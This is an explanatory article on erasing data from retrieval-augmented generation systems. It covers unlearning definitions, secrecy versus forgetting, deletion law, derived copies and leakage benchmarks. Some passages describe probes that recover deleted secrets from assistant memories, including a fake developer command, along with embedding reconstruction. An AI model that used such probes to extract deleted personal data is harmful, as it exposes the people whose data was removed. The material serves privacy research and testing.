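# Removing Knowledge from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems: Secrecy, Forgetting and How to Test for Each

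## How a retrieval-augmented system holds what it knows

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions with a language model and a searchable collection of documents. A language model by itself is a neural network that produces text from its weights, the numbers set during training. A RAG system first searches the collection and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question, so the answer can draw on text that was never in the model's training data. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Companies now use it to let a model answer from client files, product catalogues or the day's news.

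Some of what a RAG system holds will later have to be removed. A person may invoke the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, or a publisher may withdraw a text. The target is the fact, document or topic to be removed. How hard it is to remove depends on whether it is in the model's weights or in the store. The store consists of the documents and everything retrievable that the software has computed from them, including search indexes, summaries and saved answers.

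### From document to answer

Suppose a company keeps a staff file containing an employee's home address, and the address has never appeared anywhere else, on the web or in any model's training data. Call this fact the ADDRESS. The company loads the file into a RAG system for its personnel department.

Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, divide the process into two phases: indexing, which runs offline before anyone asks a question, and generation, which runs once for every question.

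Indexing begins with chunking, in which the software cuts each document into passages short enough to search. The simplest method is to make every chunk a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words), with a little overlap between neighbouring chunks. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that a fixed window can break off in mid-thought. Some newer systems instead use a language model to choose where to cut. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word chunks with no overlap. Overlap matters for removal because an address in the shared text is in two chunks from the start.

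An embedding model, itself a neural network, then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The vectors go into an index, a data structure for finding near neighbours quickly. Many systems compute more at this stage. Tang and colleagues describe two such methods. Doc2query generates questions that a document might answer and appends them to it. RAPTOR groups chunks into clusters, summarises each cluster, and then clusters and summarises the summaries. Any of these products may also contain the address, possibly in different words, and each one that does is a derived copy.

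Now somebody in personnel types a question about where the employee lives. The software embeds the question with the same embedding model it used for the chunks and looks for the k chunks whose vectors are closest. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

where q is the question's vector and d a chunk's. It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Lewis and colleagues used the plain inner product q · d and trained with k set to 5 or 10. Vector search copes well with paraphrase but is less dependable on rare words, and an employee's surname is a rare word. Many systems therefore run a keyword search such as BM25 alongside it and merge the two rankings. A further model may then reorder the candidates.

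Last, the software pastes the retrieved chunks into the prompt (the text the model receives as input), and the model generates an answer from the question and the chunks. The address passes through the model's input but does not change its weights, so if the chunk is missing next time, the model has nothing to copy the address from.

The sequence can be less rigid. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model's output determines whether to search, what to search for, which source to use and when to stop. A single question can then trigger several searches with different wording, but the store is built in the same way.

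### Why nobody edits the model

In most RAG systems the model is frozen, meaning its weights stay as they were when the developer released it. The alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the company's own documents. Tang and colleagues give the usual reasons against it. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, which customers do not have when they can use a closed model only through an interface. Even when the weights are available, fine-tuning costs more as the amount of data grows, and it can degrade abilities the model already had.

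In the original system, Lewis and colleagues trained the generator, a 400-million-parameter BART model, and the part of the retriever that encodes questions, but left the document encoder and the index unchanged. P-RAG, which Tang and colleagues list as the deepest way of joining store and model, trains a small set of weight changes for each document and merges them into the model when a search returns that document. The default, however, is to paste text into the prompt of an unchanged model, so the operator can edit the store at any time but usually cannot edit the model.

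### Two places for one fact

Lewis and colleagues called the generator's weights parametric memory and the document index non-parametric memory. Parametric knowledge is what the model can produce from its weights alone, with retrieval switched off.

One of their experiments shows how much replacing the store can change a model's answers. They built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between that copy and the 2018 one. Then they asked the same model, without retraining it, who held each office, once with each index. With the 2016 index it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 index 68% of the 2018 leaders. Accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders when the model used the 2018 index, and to 4% for the 2018 leaders when it used the 2016 index.

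That is encouraging for anyone who has to remove the ADDRESS, but the swap replaced each old answer with a new one, whereas deletion provides no replacement. The same paper reports a result closer to deletion. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved documents contained the right answer. Some of those answers may have come from passages that hinted at them rather than from the weights. But some facts were clearly in the weights. Given only "The Sun", BART without any retrieval completed the title of Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*.

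A second invented target, the BIRTHPLACE, is a novelist's place of birth. It appears in a biographical note in the company's store, and it also appeared on many of the web pages the developer used to train the model.

There is good evidence that models retain facts of this type. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) tested recall of five properties, including place of birth, for 200 people from the public database Wikidata, half of them prominent on the web. Each fact was phrased in eleven ways to check whether the model ranked the true value above 100 false ones. On a strict count, which penalises a fact for failing under some phrasings, Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known group and 22.4% of those about the lesser-known one. When success under any one phrasing was enough, the rate for the well-known group rose above 80% on every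 property. An obscure novelist's birthplace might therefore have left little trace even though it was in the training data, but the BIRTHPLACE did leave one.

A model's failure to answer also doesn't show that its weights lack the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate those a model lacks from those it has but does not produce on request. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually complete it when given the original passage up to the missing word, and as known if the model could produce it in response to several differently worded questions, including reversed ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. When the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had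 not produced directly. So if someone deletes the biographical note, asks once where the novelist was born and gets a wrong answer, that is only weak evidence that the weights don't hold the birthplace.

| Target | In the store? | In the model's training data? | What deleting the document could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADDRESS: an employee's home address | Yes | No | Removal, if the deletion also reaches every derived copy |
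| BIRTHPLACE: a novelist's place of birth | Yes | Yes | Removal from the store only; the model can still produce it from its weights |

The condition in the first row matters because information can remain after its source record is deleted. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) give the example of an old address that passes from a record into a profile summary and then into a cached response, which stays in place when the record is deleted. On the point in the second row, they write, "Deleting external state does not itself remove parametric knowledge." Some RAG systems make this problem worse. Tang and colleagues describe routing methods that prompt the model to judge whether it already has the answer and search only if it does not, so a question about the BIRTHPLACE might be answered without searching the store.

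### Machine unlearning

Removing the BIRTHPLACE from the weights is a task for machine unlearning, the branch of machine learning that aims to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model.

Let D be the training data and A the training algorithm, so that the original model is M = A(D). The forget set D_f is the part of D whose influence must be removed, and the retain set D_r is everything else. The ideal result is A(D_r), the model that training would have produced without the forget set. An unlearning algorithm U starts from M and is meant to reach the same result with less computation than retraining.

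"The same place" needs care, because training involves chance. Two runs on identical data start from different random weights and end in different models. The comparison is therefore between probability distributions over models. *Position* (2025), a paper on unlearning and AI regulation, borrows its definition from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one record. U is an (ε, δ)-unlearner if the distribution of its results is (ε, δ)-close to that of retraining. In the usual sense of that phrase, for every set S of possible models,

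P[U(M; D_f, D_r) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D_r) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. When ε and δ are both zero the distributions coincide, and this is exact unlearning. Anything looser is approximate unlearning. Xu and colleagues stress that exactness is a statement about these distributions, and that a model which matches the retrained one on some finite list of prompts has not met it.

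Retraining from scratch is exact by construction but usually too expensive for a large language model. SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, Aggregated training), which *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) summarises, is also exact and takes less computation. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs. A removal request then requires retraining only the models whose shards held the data, which is about a tenth of the work if one of ten equal shards is affected. However, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can apply such a method afterwards to a model trained without it, and give Llama 3 405B as an example. Most practical work on language models is approximate, often without any proved values of ε and δ.

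Even perfect retraining has a weakness, because the request concerns a fact and the forget set, D_f, is a set of training records. In the BIRTHPLACE example, if the developer puts the novelist's encyclopedia entry in D_f but overlooks one newspaper profile, the retrained model may still give the town. Bogen and colleagues add that a retrained model can generate a phone number even after every record containing it has been removed, because the model has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. For this reason, they put "gold standard", the common name for retraining, in quotation marks.

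The ADDRESS was never in D, so in the same notation its forget set is empty and the model is already the ideal that unlearning aims for. The ADDRESS only has to be removed from the store.

### Two meanings of "RAG unlearning"

The phrase "RAG unlearning" can refer to two nearly opposite operations.

In one sense, RAG unlearning means removing knowledge from a RAG system. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) studies this kind of unlearning. It takes a question usually applied to model weights, whether the result is indistinguishable from a system that never held the data, and applies it to retrieval systems. It examines what remains in the retrieved context after a vector database has carried out a deletion correctly. An operator who deletes the staff file and then tracks down its derived copies is doing RAG unlearning in this sense.

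The other uses retrieval to make a model behave as if it had forgotten something that is still in its weights. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed it for closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini in *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*. For each target, the operator adds an entry to the store that contains text about the target, so that the search will find it, and an instruction to keep the matter confidential. When a user asks where the novelist was born, the software retrieves the entry and gives the model the instruction along with the question. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, classes this as suppression, which restricts what a model gives out and accepts that the weights may still encode the information.

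Wang and colleagues call their method behavioural unlearning and do not offer it as a replacement for other kinds of unlearning. The method also assumes that users cannot bypass the retrieval step. Anyone who can question the model without retrieval still gets the BIRTHPLACE.

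## Choosing the standard: kept secret or forgotten

Before an operator removes the ADDRESS or the BIRTHPLACE, someone has to decide what counts as removal. The aim may be secrecy, which means that certain people can no longer get the fact out of the system, or forgetting, which means that the system ends up as if it had never held the fact. An operator can achieve either without the other, and the law does not always require the same one.

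### Secret from whom, forgotten compared with what

Secrecy depends on who is asking and what they can do. List every strategy open to the people in question, including the questions they can type, the files they can open and the hours they can spend, and call the list S. Let p₀ be their best chance of learning the target with the same effort but without the system. The system keeps the target secret from them, within a margin η, if

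P[s obtains the target from the system] ≤ p₀ + η for every strategy s in S.

A system may keep the ADDRESS secret from an employee at a chat window, however she phrases the question, but not from a database administrator who can open the file. For the BIRTHPLACE, the baseline p₀ is close to 1 because anyone can find it with a web search, so there is little left to keep secret.

The definition of forgetting depends on a reference system, the one that the same process would have produced without the target, rather than on an audience. A system has forgotten the target if the probability distribution of its whole state (weights, store and logs together) is (ε, δ)-close to that of the reference system, in the sense already given for unlearned models. When ε and δ are small, the two systems are almost impossible to tell apart, even for someone who can read every disk. A weaker definition compares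 only the systems' answers, so a system can meet it with the staff file still on disk.

Suppose a user asks for the employee's address and the system replies that it may not give it out. The address is still secret, but this is not forgetting, because a system that had never held the file would have reported finding nothing. The refusal also reveals that an address is on file. That may be harmless here, but if the user asks whether the employee has ever faced disciplinary action, a refusal may reveal the answer.

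Or suppose the operator moves the staff file from the search index to an encrypted archive and keeps the key. The address is now secret from users but not forgotten, because the administrator, or a thief who steals the key, can still read it.

Bogen and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a model has forgotten a person but still discloses their health status. A developer retrains a model without any of one person's records. A user then gives the model public details about that person, such as age group and address, and asks about their health. The model infers the answer from what it learned from the records of similar people. By the definition above, it has forgotten the person completely, because it is itself the reference system.

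The result also depends on what the reference system leaves out. CommonCanvas, an image generator that Bogen and colleagues use as an example, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Those include personal photographs, some of which show Mickey Mouse, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. It holds nothing it shouldn't if the reference model was trained without Disney's own unlicensed images, but it clearly does if the reference model was trained without any picture of the character.

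Secrecy and forgetting can also conflict. Bogen and colleagues point out that an output filter has to recognise Spiderman to stop a system from showing him, probably because its developer trained it on pictures of him. Likewise, a filter that catches the ADDRESS in every wording needs the address, or something computed from it, so installing the filter adds a copy of the information the operator is trying to remove.

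### What the formal definitions permit

The comparison with retraining covers only a trained model. Cryptographers have written broader definitions that apply to any service that collects data and receives deletion requests, including RAG systems.

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, start from the idea that deletion should leave no trace. Their model has three parties: the data collector X, the person Y who will ask for deletion, and the environment Z, which is everybody else. In the real world Y sends X some data and later asks X to delete all of it. In the ideal world Y stays silent throughout. At the end, take the contents of X's memory, state(X), together with everything the others received, view(Z). The collector is deletion-compliant if no test D that looks at both and outputs 0 or 1 can tell the two worlds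 apart:

|P[D(state(X), view(Z)) = 1 in the real world] − P[D(state(X), view(Z)) = 1 in the ideal world]| ≤ ε,

where ε is negligibly small. At ε = 0 the compliance is perfect.

The test examines memory itself, so it catches traces that a search of the contents would miss. If a server stores files side by side, the gap left by a deleted file can show how large it was and sometimes whose it was. A history-independent data structure avoids this because its layout in memory depends only on its current contents, not on past insertions and deletions. A sorted list has this property, but many hash tables mark a deleted item's cell with a "tombstone", which can reveal that something was there and what its hash value was.

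Including view(Z) has a more drastic effect, because any RAG system that tells one person what another person supplied then fails. Suppose the employee entered her own address in the staff file, and a colleague in personnel later got it from the RAG system. In the ideal world the system could not have given that answer, so it has already failed, and no later deletion can repair the failure. Garg and colleagues accept this consequence; in their view, a collector that passes data to others can no longer ensure that the data is deleted.

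They offer two relaxations. In the first, the ideal-world user sends different content instead of nothing, so the collector may remember that it deleted something but not what. The second, conditional deletion-compliance, covers a collector that passes data to another firm, provided that firm also deletes on request. Their example is a small company that rents storage from a larger one. A RAG operator that keeps its index with a database provider is in the same position.

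Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that this definition confuses deletion with privacy. Their definition lets users see each other's data and requires only that a simulator, a program that receives only view(Z), can produce a state indistinguishable from the collector's state after deletion. If it can, the collector has kept nothing about the requester beyond what other people already have. This protection is weak once anyone else has seen the data, because the simulator then has it too. When the colleague in personnel has received the address, the collector may keep it permanently.

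Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, take a position between the two, which they call deletion-as-control. After Alice asks for deletion, the service's state and future behaviour must not depend on her data, except where the data have already affected what other people did. To make this exact, let R be the random bits the service used and q the messages that everyone except Alice sent it. Replay q to a fresh copy of the service, with Alice absent and with substitute random bits R′. The service complies if there is a way to choose R′ such that

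R′ is (ε, δ)-close to R in distribution, and P[replayed state = actual state] ≥ 1 − δ.

In other words, the state the service ended up in has a plausible explanation in which Alice never took part.

Applied to a RAG system, this definition requires deleting copies made by the software but allows copies made by other people to remain. When the colleague asked where the employee lives, the software saved its answer in a cache. In the replay, the colleague asks the same question, but the fresh system has no address to give, so a cached answer containing the address must be deleted. Suppose the colleague also typed the address into a memo and uploaded it. The memo is one of the messages in q, so the replay reproduces it and it may stay.

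| Definition | The answer the colleague received | The cached copy of that answer | The colleague's memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with retraining | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| Garg and colleagues | Already a breach | Must go | Follows from an earlier breach |
| Godin and Lamontagne | Allowed | May stay | May stay |
| Cohen and colleagues | Allowed | Must go | May stay |

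The definitions also set different requirements for models. Differentially private training limits how much any one person's data can change the result. Under deletion-as-control, an operator who trained a model this way and then discarded the dataset can leave the model alone when a request arrives, because there is almost nothing to undo. If all the contributors ask for deletion, the comparison with retraining requires a model about as good as one trained on an empty dataset, while deletion-as-control lets the operator keep the accurate one. Some researchers reject any definition of unlearning that an operator can meet by doing nothing. Cohen and colleagues disagree, and their argument is convincing for a single request. But the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of people who ask together, and Cohen and colleagues would not let differential privacy excuse a company that had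 gathered its data without proper consent.

A larger gap for RAG systems is that the cryptographic definitions protect only data that the requester supplied, while much of what a company holds about a person comes from someone else. Godin and Lamontagne state that removing what somebody else uploaded about a person is outside the scope of their work. If a manager rather than the employee filled in the staff file, the manager belongs to the environment, the replay reproduces the file, and deletion-as-control is satisfied even though the address is still in the store. Garg and colleagues allow Y to represent several users or part of one, so one repair is to let Y stand for every upload that contains the address, whoever made it. The operator then has to find all those uploads, and the definition includes no method for finding them.

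None of this detects a dishonest operator either. Garg and colleagues assume that the collector wants to comply, since a malicious one can always keep a secret copy.

Xu and colleagues distinguish five operations that people often lump together. *Data deletion* removes a source record. *State deletion* removes an item from a context, index, cache or memory. *Behavioural suppression* blocks an output but may leave the target's influence recoverable. *Parametric unlearning* changes the weights to try to remove the target. *System-level unlearning* coordinates such steps across every component the request covers, then checks that the target stays gone after later use and updates.

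Their criterion for success is a set of thresholds and not a proof. Let V be the target's measured remaining influence along a path p, such as "question, search, answer", for a person with access a, at a time h after the removal. The removal passes if

V(p, a, h) ≤ ε_p for every path, kind of access and time on the agreed list,

and if the system also remains useful and has changed little elsewhere. The operator must set the thresholds before looking at the results. A pass supports a claim about the listed paths and times only, which is less than the cryptographic definitions promise, but an operator can actually check it. Xu and colleagues also forbid an obvious trick. The request fixes the boundary, so an operator who cannot inspect a provider's backup must report it as unresolved and may not declare it out of scope. Under this rule the colleague's memo has to go whenever the request covers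 it, no matter who typed it.

### Whether suppression counts as unlearning

Bogen and colleagues think it is a mistake to call suppression unlearning. They write that suppression methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and look more like alignment techniques, which train or steer a model towards preferred behaviour. Their main objection is that the information may still be in the weights and may still surface or affect other answers. Hiding a piece of training data from the output probably won't satisfy a statute that requires its removal. An operator who treats suppression and unlearning as interchangeable may also promise the wrong one.

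The best defence of behavioural unlearning is that Wang and colleagues present it only as a complement to other methods. Their definition is correspondingly modest. It requires the system's answers about the target to differ substantially from the original model's and its answers about everything else to stay the same, but it includes no comparison with a reference system. A model that refuses to discuss the novelist's birthplace meets this definition, as does one that names the wrong town, though neither need resemble a model that never learned the birthplace.

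This defines secrecy from ordinary users, which is enough for some requests. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that, depending on the law, suppression may be sufficient, and it may matter whether the information comes out only when someone uses the system in an unusual, adversarial way. Secrecy from ordinary users is not enough when the request is for erasure, because the operator can still reach the target.

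### What the law asks for

Article 17(1) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives a person the right to obtain "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her without undue delay" on certain grounds. *Right of deletion*, a notice from the Spanish tax authority, Agencia Tributaria, lists several of these grounds. They include cases where the controller, the organisation responsible for the data, no longer needs them for the original purpose, and cases where the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis remains. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal obligations, archiving in the public interest and legal claims. An employer with a legal duty to keep payroll records might therefore keep a person's address in those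 records but still have to remove it from the RAG system.

The law does not define "erasure" precisely, though the word suggests forgetting. Garg and colleagues read the GDPR as covering the data but not everything computed from them, which is less than their own definition requires. That reading does little to narrow what a RAG operator must erase, because a summary or cached answer that still states where the employee lives is itself personal data about her. The safest standard for the store is therefore forgetting, judged by comparison with a store built without her data.

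It is less clear whether Article 17 applies to a model's weights. Machine learning researchers often assume that it does, but Bogen and colleagues describe the point as still under debate. The closest thing to an official test is in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across Europe. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous, meaning that it holds no personal data in the legal sense, only if two likelihoods are both "insignificant": that someone directly extracts personal data about the people whose data went into the model, and that someone obtains such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the controller "or another person" is reasonably likely to use.

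In the terms used here, this is a secrecy standard with a very wide audience. It contains no reference system, so a model may keep whatever it learned from a person's data as long as nobody can realistically get the data back out. But the audience includes the operator, who can switch off a filter or question the model without the store, so under this wording a confidentiality instruction in the store does nothing to make the model anonymous. The EDPB rejects the idea that every model trained on personal data is anonymous. It leaves each case to national authorities, which are to review the controller's documentation.

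It also considers a developer who trained a model on personal data unlawfully and then anonymised it. If operating the model afterwards involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that operation, and the earlier breach should not affect it. A standard based on forgetting would be stricter. The GDPR still applies to any personal data that a company collects and processes while using the anonymised model, which on a natural reading includes the staff files in its RAG store. If the model still holds personal data, authorities should consider whether a company deploying another developer's model checked appropriately that the developer had trained it lawfully.

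The best-known ruling on the right to be forgotten required only that information be kept secret from some people. In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos*, decided in 2014 under the directive that preceded the GDPR, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an authority may order a search engine to remove links from the results of a search on a person's name. The page itself may stay online, and the order can apply even if publishing the page was lawful. The court reasoned that a name search assembles a structured profile from information that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. It also required removal to be balanced against the public's interest in finding the page, which can weigh more when the person has a role in public life.

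This kind of secrecy hides information from only some people. Google removes the result from searches on the requester's name but not from other searches, so someone who knows what else to search for can still find it. Cohen and colleagues admit that no existing formal definition, including theirs, captures protection that works only against people who make little effort. In a later ruling, summarised by Bogen and colleagues, the same court limited the duty to the versions of the search engine for EU member states. For those versions, it asked for measures that prevent users from reaching the links through a name search, or at least "seriously discourage" them.

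A RAG operator should be careful about relying on *Google Spain*. The CJEU treated the search engine's processing as separate from and additional to the publisher's. A company that indexes other people's web pages is in a similar position to the search engine and might comply by removing the page from answers to questions about the person. A company that searches its own staff files is both search engine and publisher, and the ruling gives it no reason to keep the file.

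India has recently moved in the same direction as *Google Spain*. *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (Mishra, 2026) reports that the Delhi High Court held on 29 May 2026, in *Laksh Singh Yadav versus Union of India and others*, that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to privacy. Under the ruling, people may ask for personal information in online court records to be removed or masked when continued access does disproportionate harm to their privacy, dignity or reputation. Masking is suppression, since a court can hide a name in the online copy and keep its own file intact. The case concerned court records, and its implications for language models are so far a matter of lawyers' opinions. Several of the lawyers Mishra interviewed expect the duty to become one of preventing disclosure, because they consider complete removal from a trained model infeasible at present.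 One called the ruling a shift from deletion to "controlled discoverability".

Inferred facts need separate treatment. Bogen and colleagues argue that if a system works out someone's health status and stores the result, the operator may have to delete that record. If the system could work out the status when asked but hasn't stored it, suppression fits better because there is no record to delete.

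### Requests that are not about privacy

US copyright law protects an author's expression, not the facts or ideas expressed. A publisher that withdraws a text may want the stored copy deleted and may also want the system to stop giving answers that closely reproduce it. Deleting the copy is forgetting. Preventing such answers is a form of secrecy, and it is hard to specify because courts judge "substantial similarity" case by case and no formula captures it. A broad filter will also block parody and criticism, which the law may permit. Retraining a model without a work doesn't guarantee that its output won't resemble the work, as CommonCanvas shows. If a retrained model still produces a similar passage, the developer may argue in court that the publisher's text wasn't the cause, but the retraining is weak evidence of this because quotations and adaptations of the text may have remained in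 the training data.

Removing one document does less than it seems to when the content is dangerous, such as instructions for making a toxic molecule. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer can take a particular paper out of the training data but cannot remove a general ability that the model learned from many sources. The standard for such content is secrecy, meaning that nobody should be able to get usable instructions, even people who work hard to extract them. If the weights are public, those people can run the model without its filters, so any protection has to be in the weights themselves.

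An outdated fact usually needs to be neither kept secret nor forgotten. A system should give the current name when asked who holds an office, but still give the old one when asked who held it in 2016. Replacing the document may be enough, as it mostly was when Lewis and colleagues replaced one Wikipedia index with another. Xu and colleagues call the equivalent change to a model "knowledge editing", and they accept it as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for remnants of the old association.

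| Request | Standard needed | What the operator must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy: erase a person's data, such as the ADDRESS | Forgetting in the store; if the model learned the data too, the EDPB's test of insignificant likelihood is the best available guide | A reference store without the data or anything derived from them; for the model, an audience that includes the operator |
| Privacy: make published information harder to find | Secrecy | Which searches count, such as those on the person's name, and in which countries |
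| Copyright: withdraw a text | Forgetting for the stored copy; secrecy for answers that closely reproduce it | Which copies and adaptations the request covers, and how close is too close |
| Dangerous content | Secrecy against determined attackers | What access attackers have, above all whether they have the weights |
| Outdated fact | Correction; neither secrecy nor forgetting | Which questions should get the new answer and which the old one |

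## Finding every record that carries the fact

To erase the ADDRESS from the store, the operator first needs a list of everything there that contains it. The staff file is the obvious entry and is rarely the only one. Xu and colleagues define the complete list, which they call the closure of a removal request, as a union of three sets:

Closure = Seed ∪ Desc(Seed) ∪ Restore.

Seed is the set of all records that hold the target, within the boundary set by the request. Desc(Seed), its descendants, is everything copied or computed from those records, directly or indirectly. Restore is everything that could bring back any part of Seed or Desc(Seed).

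Suppose the address in the staff file falls in the overlap between two chunks. Both chunks belong on the list, and so do their embeddings, because an attacker can often reconstruct much of a text from its embedding. While indexing the file, the software also wrote a short profile of the employee that includes the address. Later it cached the answer it gave to the colleague in personnel, who typed the address into a memo. The database takes a snapshot every night, and once a week the software rebuilds the index from a shared folder that still contains the original file.

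| Item | Part of the closure | How the operator can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff file | Seed | Search for the employee's name |
| Colleague's memo | Seed | Search the contents of the store; nothing links the memo to the staff file |
| Two overlapping chunks and their vectors | Desc | Look up the document number saved with each chunk |
| Profile summary | Desc | Check which chunks the software summarised, if it kept a record |
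| Cached answer | Desc | Check which chunks were in the prompt, if the cache kept a record |
| Last night's snapshot | Restore | Check the backup schedule |
| Original in the shared folder | Restore | Check where the indexing software reads from |

The formula defines what belongs on the list but gives no procedure for compiling it, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. An operator can follow lineage (the record of what the software computed from what) or search the records' contents. Lineage leads to the profile summary even if the summary has reworded the address, but it misses the memo, because a person typed it. A text search for the street name finds the memo but misses a summary that says the employee lives above the bakery. Most operators will need both methods. By Xu and colleagues' standard, an operator whose software kept no lineage cannot claim that the list is complete.

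Suppose the operator deletes the file and its chunks but overlooks the cache. A search of the index no longer returns the address, so a check of the index passes, but the next person to ask the colleague's question still gets the saved answer. Xu and colleagues call this split forgetting: removal has worked in one place, but another path covered by the request still exposes the target, lets someone reconstruct it, or leads the system to act on it. In the last case, for example, the system might no longer give out the address but still book the employee's taxi to the right street.

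### Copies that the software made

Most measurements of how often a derived copy reveals the target come from chat assistants with long-term memory. These assistants save past conversations and search them before answering, so they are RAG systems whose documents are conversations.

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a canary in each of 50 chat histories from LongMemEval, a test of long-term recall. A canary is an invented secret that a model could not know from anywhere else. Here, it was a "private session token" such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, one of about 5.6 billion possible strings. After deleting the canary in various ways, they tried to recover it with a direct question, a request for everything the assistant remembered about the user, and a fake developer command. They scored raw records and summaries separately and reported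 the worse of the two. The figures below are for an assistant that summarised each conversation as a set of key facts.

| Deletion method | Residual, Gemma 3 12B | Residual, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the canary from the raw records only | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Also recompute the raw records' vectors and write new summaries from the cleaned text | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Remove it from raw records and summaries, and recompute all vectors | 0 | 0 |
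| Replace it everywhere with a redaction mark, and recompute all vectors | 0 | 0 |

Cleaning only the raw records had no measurable effect, since GPT-4o-mini output the canary at a rate of 0.20 when the researchers deleted nothing. The second row is more surprising, because a summary of cleaned text should also be clean. Lei and colleagues attribute the leak to old summaries that the system had not fully removed before it wrote new ones.

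A residual of 0.20 probably understates the danger to the ADDRESS. The residual is low because the summaries had already left out most of the canaries. When the assistant stored the user's own words instead, Gemma revealed 83% of the canaries before any deletion. Summarising tends to drop random codes but keep ordinary facts, and a summary of key facts is meant to include details like a home address. The zeros are also easier to reach in this experiment than in practice, because the deletion procedure received the exact string to remove and the test counted only exact repetitions. A reworded copy could have escaped both.

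In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate when the summary simply joined the original records. They built pairs of assistants. One received a secret code, summarised its records and then deleted the record containing the code. The other, a reference system, went through the same steps without receiving the code. One direct question recovered the code from the first assistant, which ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 that used unfamiliar wording and names. The reference system never produced the code, so the whole difference comes from the surviving summary.

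Saleh and colleagues then deleted by lineage, discarding every summary whose listed sources included the deleted record and rebuilding it from the remaining records. Recovery fell to zero. However, they had designed the memory to have complete lineage, and they call the result an idealised upper bound on what such deletion can do.

New records can also appear after the operator has compiled the list, because a system that leaks the target may save its own answer. In 76 cases where Qwen had revealed the code, it did so again in a new session 64 times when the software had saved nothing, and all 76 times when the software had saved the answer to memory. Two other models showed no consistent effect. Still, an operator should stop the software from saving new answers during the deletion, or compile the list again afterwards.

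### Facts that the remaining documents imply

Everything in Seed and Desc either contains the target or comes from something that did. A fact can also follow from documents that meet neither condition. *AfterDeleteBench* includes a simple case, in which separate records hold three labelled parts of a code, along with a public rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the code in 62–99% of cases. When one part was missing, they never rebuilt it, but they still gave out the other two parts.

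Ordinary documents can combine in the same way. After the staff file and all its derived copies have gone, four records remain in the company's store:

- a minibus timetable with a first stop at 12 Mill Lane;
- an email mentioning that the minibus collects the employee first, at her own front door;
- a florist's invoice for a bouquet delivered to 12 Mill Lane on 3 May;
- an email saying that the company sent flowers to her home that day.

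The timetable and the minibus email together reveal her address, as do the invoice and the flowers email, but no single record does. To block both deductions, the operator has to delete at least one record from each pair. Deleting the two emails disrupts the company least, since it needs the timetable to run the minibus and the invoice for its accounts.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, state the general condition. Let D be the records that state the fact outright. A sufficient set S is a combination of other records that implies the fact and would stop implying it if any one of them were missing. A set of deletions X works if

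D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set S.

So X must include all of D and a cut, which is a set of records containing at least one from every sufficient set.

The same problem arises for a model's weights. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made the idea exact. Let K be the facts a model knows, R a set of rules for deducing one fact from others, and Ω(K, R) everything that follows from K under those rules. Removing a set of facts U "deeply unlearns" the target k if

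k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

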